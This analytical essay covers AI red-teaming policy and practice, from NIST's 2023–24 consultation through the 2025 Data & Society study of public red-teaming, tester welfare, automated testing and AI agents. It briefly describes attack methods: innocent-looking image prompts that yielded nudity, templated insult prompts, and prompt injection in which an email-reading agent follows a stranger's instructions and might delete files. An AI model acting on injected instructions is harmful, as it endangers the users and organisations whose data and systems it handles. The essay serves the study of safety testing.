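The validity objection is weaker for some of what the order called for. If the government wants to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, a test in which the model looks for such flaws comes close to measuring that ability. The objection is stronger for a hiring tool or a benefits system, where the outcome depends on what staff do with the output.

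The authors argue, unusually in this debate, that the biggest obstacles to audits are often not technical. An independent auditor who wants to certify a system for a customer needs data and model access from the developer. Contracts rarely provide for this access and regulations rarely require it, so the auditor has to negotiate with a company that may prefer not to be examined. The authors describe the question as "who gets to audit whom and under what circumstances". NIST can't rewrite contracts or demand access, but it could publish templates for these relationships, which auditors and customers could cite as normal practice.

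The OMB memorandum offers some support for this, even though the federal government has far more bargaining power than most customers. OMB expected that agencies might lack access to the code, model or data of systems they used. In that case, it told them to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. During the consultation, companies had also objected that documenting their training data could expose trade secrets.

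The argument is less convincing where technical problems are played down. No evidence is given for the suspicion that current limits on explaining and interpreting models will be resolved once auditors have had the chance to experiment. Reuel and colleagues found a shortage of technical tools, which suggests otherwise. An auditor with full access to a model's internal numbers may still be unable to tell what the model will do.

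### Red-teaming standards

The comment's three paragraphs on red-teaming are based on the October 2023 brief. Data & Society argues that NIST should present red-teaming as one practice among several and build the brief's conditions into its standards, including well-defined flaws and redress for people already harmed. It says NIST must "resist establishing a singular practice" as the answer to complex problems.

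NIST had hardly proposed to do that. Its request listed 12 possible topics on red-teaming, including the method's limitations, the practices that could fill the gaps, and how red-teaming could complement other techniques. It also asked who should be on a red team, in what order the team should work, whether small organisations could afford it, and whether to test a model alone or the whole product around it. In its paragraphs on the subject, Data & Society addressed the first group of questions but said little about the second, although NIST had said it was especially interested in specific, actionable information.

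CSET put red-teaming first among the six topics in its own response, which drew on its earlier analysis *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* Two other topics covered how to define errors and incidents and what technical measures they call for. Data & Society emphasises who takes part in an assessment and who can see the results, while CSET gives more space to what an organisation does after a system fails.

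### Present harms and severe risks

In March 2024, Data & Society joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. According to Data & Society, the signatories wanted NIST and its new AI Safety Institute to keep a broad view of safety. They argued that work on theoretical risks should begin with the ways AI already harms people, and that NIST should not lose its reputation for scientific integrity by attending to speculative dangers.

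The argument about integrity is the stronger of the two. Researchers can examine a wrongful arrest after a false face match, count similar cases and test whether a remedy works, but they have no cases to study for a catastrophe that has not happened. The institute's NIST comment also cites a letter in which the House science committee warned that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity.

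GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* focuses on dual-use foundation models. GovAI researches AI governance, but the submission gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. It recommends that developers map out how the most severe harms could come about, run evaluations and red-team tests throughout development, and decide in advance which results would indicate an unacceptable risk. For decisions such as whether to release a model, it recommends that developers estimate the risk numerically where they can.

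These recommendations make sense if some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. A regulator can correct a biased hiring tool once applicants complain, though the correction comes late for those already rejected. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, regulators would have no second chance to prevent the harm. A rule that starts with documented harms would address this kind of danger last.

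The two sides disagree less about methods. GovAI's submission also calls for outside scrutiny, monitoring after release and incident reports to the authorities. By the institute's own criteria, red-teaming suits many severe risks rather well, since few people would dispute that a model has failed if it supplies a working recipe for a pathogen. The 2023 brief expected red-teaming to do worst on discrimination, which the signatories wanted NIST to continue to consider. NIST could therefore have used red-teaming mainly for severe misuse and other methods for present harms. The main conflict is over staff and money, and neither submission proposes how to divide them.

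Some dangers that were once speculative have also become present. In 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as significant threats that could find and target unknown software flaws on their own. An agency that had waited for documented cases of this kind would have started late, though this example does not vindicate every forecast of catastrophe.

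### After the revocation

NIST published the generative AI companion to its framework in July 2024. Passages in it that resemble the institute's comment would be weak evidence that the comment influenced NIST, because NIST had been asking about the limits of red-teaming before the institute wrote it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its instruction to collect red-team results. Three days later, a new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). OMB replaced its memorandum on 3 April.

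More of the OMB memorandum survived the change of government than might be expected. Friedler and Selbst compared the two versions and found that the new one kept testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals and the duty to stop using systems that fall short. It dropped the explicit discussion of equity and the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI decision and let them opt out. Friedler worked on the earlier version and so has a stake in finding continuity, but the article quotes both versions side by side, which lets readers check the comparison. Some of the continuity is due to two Acts of Congress, from 2020 and 2022, which require OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, whoever is president.

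Testing of the most capable models returned in a different form in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies are to design a classified benchmarking process to determine which models the scheme covers, based on their cyber capabilities. The Record reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing but criticised the administration for scrapping a Biden order that did some of the same things.

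The 2023 order required companies to report, and its definition of red-teaming included discriminatory outputs. The 2026 order is voluntary and deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, a change that the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent shift from safety to security. Outsiders also cannot check whether a classified benchmark measures the right thing. Secrecy may be justified when the test questions could help an attacker, but it rules out the public disclosure that the institute wanted from red-teaming.

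The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part in the voluntary scheme and that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation.

State law matters more because there is no general federal duty to test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly" burden of differing state laws. Chen and Oduro take the opposite side in an institute brief, *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, proposed in Congress, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

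## The 2025 study of public red-teaming

On 9 February 2025, twenty days after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Data & Society published *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study much longer than its 2023 brief on what red-teaming can and cannot show. Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and five colleagues wrote it as a joint project with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which had helped host the DEF CON event. The study covers how practitioners do red-teaming, what developers do with the results, and what members of the public get from taking part.

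### Three events and 26 interviews

The researchers surveyed the literature, observed three public events and interviewed 26 people, whom they found through their own networks and earlier interviewees. Eleven had industry backgrounds. The rest included academics, contract testers, and community college students who had taken part at DEF CON. Most interviewees appear under pseudonyms.

After DEF CON, the researchers observed the AI Democracy Projects, which in January 2024 tested how five leading language models answered questions about elections. Proof News, a news organisation, ran the test with a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The testers included state and local election officials as well as specialists in AI and elections. An interface sent each prompt to all five models, and the testers rated the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. A local official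 can immediately spot an answer that gives the wrong polling hours, which a hacker at DEF CON might miss. The side-by-side comparison resembles the platform Data & Society recommended to NIST soon afterwards.

In February 2024 SeedAI, one of the DEF CON organisers, held an event with the community group Black Tech Street in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The organisers called it purple-teaming, meaning collaborative rather than adversarial testing. Participants looked for flaws and tried out practical uses in "key areas of Black life". In one challenge they used a model to draft a launch plan for their own business idea, including finances and marketing. One participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir, and the model could not answer.

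Participants' comments on public red-teaming are mostly about DEF CON, because all but one of the interviews took place between August and December 2023, before the two later events. The exception was a May 2024 interview with a Greenwood participant. The study's list of interviewees identifies nobody as a tester from the AI Democracy Projects.

### How practitioners run a test

According to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, most generative AI red-teaming follows four steps. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the evidence so that the developer can reduce the problem and test later models. Practitioners agree on this outline but disagree about how to carry out almost every part of it.

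Most of them would test shortly before release. Pravin, who works on responsible AI, preferred to wait until the application was settled, because testers then know who will use it and for what. Philip, an academic, gave a stronger reason to finish testing before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can no longer remove a dangerous capability. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still intervene.

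David, who audits algorithms, objected that a tester who tries as many things as possible is not behaving like a user. A model may draw every nurse as a white woman, but David thought this mattered less if nobody asked it for pictures of nurses. He wanted testers to imagine possible failures before release and study real users afterwards. The only real obstacle to doing both is cost. Jasmine, an AI safety practitioner, said that her team red-teamed only major releases because testing every small change would be too expensive and slow.

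The choice of testers is another source of disagreement. Zhì, an expert on AI risk management, complained that developers recruited people with no training in testing and that nobody questioned whether their results were valid. Others thought knowledge of the subject mattered more than training in testing. Paras, another responsible AI practitioner, said the danger in a medical system was wrong advice, which only a medical expert could recognise, and joked that a customer who had paid a billion dollars for the system would not use it to produce swear words. Roxana, a physician who also works on machine learning, added that models may do well on licensing exam questions that don't reflect how doctors practise.

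The study describes a third kind of knowledge, cultural expertise, which comes from belonging to a group or place. At DEF CON, a student who chose the name GNAReddy asked a model about the small town in India where she grew up and got only a general answer. The study counts this as a hallucination, meaning an invented answer, although her description fits a vague answer better. Either way, she could see that the model lacked information about the town. The interviews give good reasons for including each kind of expert, but the study did not compare what different teams found when they tested the same model.

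Organisers also have to decide how much to tell the testers. In an early exercise, Anthropic asked crowdworkers, people paid per task through an online platform, to make its model behave badly and let them judge what was harmful. Pravin supported this approach because workers who must follow someone else's definition of harm have to set aside their own values. Paras valued a fixed list of harms because open instructions can leave known ones untested, but noticed that people given a list tend to rely on it even when told to look further.

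The Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in July 2023, named four broad categories of unsafe image and asked the public for innocent-looking prompts that produced them. Prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean", for example, produced nudity. This approach partly resolves the tension in the 2023 brief between defining failures clearly and finding unexpected ones. It also helps with the problem that, as Paras put it, "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

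Payment can undo the benefit of open instructions. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers raised their earnings by reusing a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Automation avoids per-task payment and can produce far more prompts. In 2022, DeepMind used one language model to write prompts for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, testing roughly ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers had. The larger dataset helped the researchers discover that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the training data, and they recommended removing it. Sam, who works on responsible AI in industry, still wondered how anyone could trust a red-teaming model's report, since a person has to decide what to do about it.

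### After someone finds a flaw

Paras compared red-teaming to a rapid test for COVID-19, because only a positive result tells you much. Even a positive result is only the start of the work, because "you cannot make a policy on one example", as Paras explained. Colleagues look for similar outputs and check whether they match a known type of harm. If they don't, someone has to define a new type, which takes a long time. The company has to finish this step before it can measure how often the failure occurs, and measuring some harms first delays work on the others.

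Fixing the flaw is harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty code and send out an update. Zhì said there was no such thing as a definitive patch for a model. Retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so developers usually adjust it with smaller-scale training or change the system around it, for instance by filtering outputs or rewriting users' prompts. These changes can go wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era after its developers had it add diversity terms to prompts, unseen by users, to stop it from drawing, say, only white chief executives.

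Jasmine also said that the people who train a model know most about how to reduce harm but cannot see how customers will adapt it, while the customers who can see this lack the knowledge to reduce the harm. She was making the institute's sociotechnical argument from a modeller's point of view, and her account is some of the study's best evidence because she was describing the limits of her own job.

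Contract testers seldom learn what developers do with their findings. After one exercise, David understood that the developer might use the prompts to update its safety filters and might revise its content policy, but never found out whether it had done either. Because of confidentiality agreements, some testers chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company that had hired them, in case doing so later stopped them from speaking about it in public. These agreements can therefore keep a developer from learning about a flaw that only it can fix. The study does not say how many testers withheld a problem for this reason.

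Emily, an AI safety practitioner who had co-organised a public competition, thought openness would do more good than any other change, because companies now decide what to report. The 2023 brief had also recommended disclosure, but the study gives more weight to its drawbacks. Attackers can use a published flaw, and companies that expect publicity may choose easy tests. In other fields, some organisations have taken machines offline before a security test to avoid embarrassment. The study points to coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. This works well for conventional software, but it is less clear when the developer of an AI model has done enough, because nobody can definitively patch the model.

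People who tested a model without an invitation also risked losing their accounts or being sued, because US law did not protect this kind of good-faith research.

### What participants get out of it

Zuri, a community college student who took part at DEF CON, liked the idea of more equal power over AI but worried that participants might give away personal information without realising it. Zuri said the companies appeared from the outside to be listening to communities, but on the inside "they're just harvesting data". This suspicion is reasonable, because according to the study such events help developers build datasets, but the study does not establish what each company did with the conversations.

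Amari, another student, wanted more people from the Black community to attend so they would not fall behind children already using chatbots. Gavin, a cybersecurity practitioner, thought that making a model say anything you want teaches you not to trust it. Whistledown, the Greenwood participant, found the event too advanced for a room of beginners and compared it to giving caviar to a baby.

These participants were judging the events as education, which is a different purpose from finding flaws. *Experimental Publics*, a later paper from the same project that draws on 28 interviews, makes this distinction explicit by separating instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. Instrumental feedback improves the system, for example by adding to a dataset or a measure of how often a model breaks its rules. Deliberative feedback contributes to public oversight, because people discuss what the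 model should do and how to hold its makers to account. The paper traces the distinction to a 1920s dispute between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought modern life was too complex for ordinary citizens to govern and preferred experts. Dewey thought experts could not know what people needed without hearing from them.

The DEF CON event gave developers thousands of conversations to use as instrumental feedback. It did much less for deliberation, because participants had no say in what the companies did next.

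### An older and wider meaning

The brief treated red-teaming as a narrow technical exercise that needed other methods alongside it. The 2025 study partly reverses this view, arguing that military and security red teams already examined whole organisations, including their people and procedures, and that generative AI developers adopted mainly the part that involves prompting. Will, who works in cybersecurity, said that his job as a red-teamer was to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models.

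The older practice included several methods besides probing a system for weaknesses. In alternative analysis, someone makes the strongest case for a different reading of the evidence. In simulations, participants act out an attack or an accident. In a related exercise called a pre-mortem, they assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. A pre-mortem at Duke's hospital might have led someone to ask who would carry the Sepsis Watch warnings to the doctors. In 2023, the RAND Corporation used a simulation to study biological weapons, in which participants played attackers and made plans with and without a language model. By comparing the plans, researchers could measure what the model added, which they could not do from a list of alarming replies.

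The study gives a better account of red-teaming than the brief does, but it has two weaknesses. Much of its picture of military practice comes from handbooks and a book by Micah Zenko, which is also its source on organisations that rig their own tests. The study is therefore partly comparing older red-teaming as instructors recommend it with AI red-teaming as companies do it. Its broader definition of red-teaming also blurs the brief's main recommendation. The brief recommended algorithmic impact assessments as a supplement to red-teaming, but the study's appendix, which sets out 12 design choices for red-teaming, lists such an assessment as an example of a holistic exercise. If red-teaming can include an impact assessment, a company that says it has red-teamed its model has told the public very little. The appendix would help if companies had to state their choices, such as who led the exercise,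 how they paid the testers and what they agreed to disclose.

The study also criticizes developers for inviting the public only once a system exists. Participants can report that a model is biased but cannot help decide whether to build it or what it is for. Developers might reply that models are always under revision and that today's feedback shapes the next one. The study answers that turning public concerns into labelled data is a very narrow form of participation, like the button for reporting a post on social media. It is right that giving feedback differs from helping decide what gets built, but it does not describe a working procedure for involving the public earlier or say whose view should prevail when communities disagree.

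The study's most concrete proposal is a "reasonable expectation of safety", modelled on the expectation of privacy. The test would be whether a person expected to be safe, for instance because they followed the system's usage policy, and whether the public considers that expectation reasonable. The example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a death in the family. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

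The case fits the proposal, although the tribunal decided it under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation. Other cases would be harder. Companies write their own usage policies, so they could narrow the protection by forbidding more uses. A system can also harm people who have never used it, as when a model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person.

### The testers' own safety

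Data & Society held a panel on the study on 20 February 2025. The speakers were Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside testers, Camille François of Columbia University, Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research, and Briana Vecchione, one of the study's authors. Blili-Hamelin, another author, moderated, so the panel was more a friendly discussion than an independent review. The outline in Data & Society's *Red Teaming Generative AI Harm* lists Ahmad's topic as the value of human red-teaming and François's as global policy and open-source infrastructure.

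Two students reviewed the recording, and their posts give a partial, second-hand account of the discussion. According to *Blog 5* (2025), the speakers argued that human judgement catches problems that testers would otherwise overlook, and that testing should start before release. *Blog Post 5* says the speakers discussed the lack of common standards after the government withdrew its order. They saw an advantage in this, since varied methods might make testing faster and more creative. The student was less convinced and expected some companies to do nothing, or to cut costs at the testers' expense.

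Gillespie spoke about labour, which he and three Microsoft colleagues also discuss in their essay on red-teaming. To test a model, a red-teamer may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, devise a plan and read what the model produces. Gillespie and his colleagues compare this with content moderation, where workers developed post-traumatic stress after removing violent and abusive posts. They argue that red-teaming adds a further danger, "moral injury", because testers deliberately act against their own values. They acknowledge that little research exists on red-teamers, and their essay reports no new data. The comparison with moderators is plausible, but it doesn't show how many testers are harmed.

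The organisers at DEF CON took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they don't know it is there.

The two works also differ over cultural expertise. The 2025 study describes people who can recognise an insult to their own community as valuable. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative, especially when they are unpaid. Payment would help, but paying per task can reward speed over thought, as the example of Anthropic's crowdworkers shows. The 2025 study cannot resolve this question because none of its interviewees is listed as a crowdworker. Emma, an academic who tested models for several companies, found the work worthwhile and pointed out that she did not depend on it for a living.

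### Automated testers and AI agents

The interviewees were mostly describing chatbots in 2023. By 2024, in OpenAI's talk *Red Teaming AI Systems*, Ahmad was describing a broader practice, a continuous process involving internal teams, outside experts and automated systems. The software company Scale AI recommends in a podcast that developers test again with every release, because upgrades often improve a model's performance while loosening its safety constraints. If that is right, Jasmine's practice of testing only major releases would miss some failures. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the advice, but automation weakens the objection that frequent tests cost too much.

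Automated testers have also become more capable. The study cites Anthropic's 2024 view that automated attacks might be less novel than human ones. Models such as Mythos have since made that view outdated in software security. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate the judgement of contested harms such as demeaning jokes. They also warn that automation could hide the remaining human testers and divert money from their care.

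Automation can repeat the blind spots of the people who set it up. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a separate study of practitioners who build red-teaming datasets, found that their idea of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Automated tests that use such a dataset will have the same gaps, no matter how many times they are run.

With AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, the risk "shifts from informational to operational", in Scale AI's words. Gavin had identified part of the problem in 2023, noting that a language model receives its instructions and the user's input in the same space, so it can treat that input as an instruction. An agent that reads email might therefore follow an instruction in a stranger's message. A chatbot that made this error would give a bad reply, but an agent with access to a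 company's files might delete them.

Some disputes in the study should be easier to settle with agents. Two people who disagree about whether a reply is offensive will probably agree that an agent should not have deleted a customer's records. Gavin's advice to repair the system around a model also becomes more useful, because a developer can limit which files an agent can access even if nobody can make the model reliable. But testers have to follow an agent over many steps, with its tools connected, and know the work well enough to notice a mistake. A short chat with a model, like those at DEF CON, would miss many of these failures.
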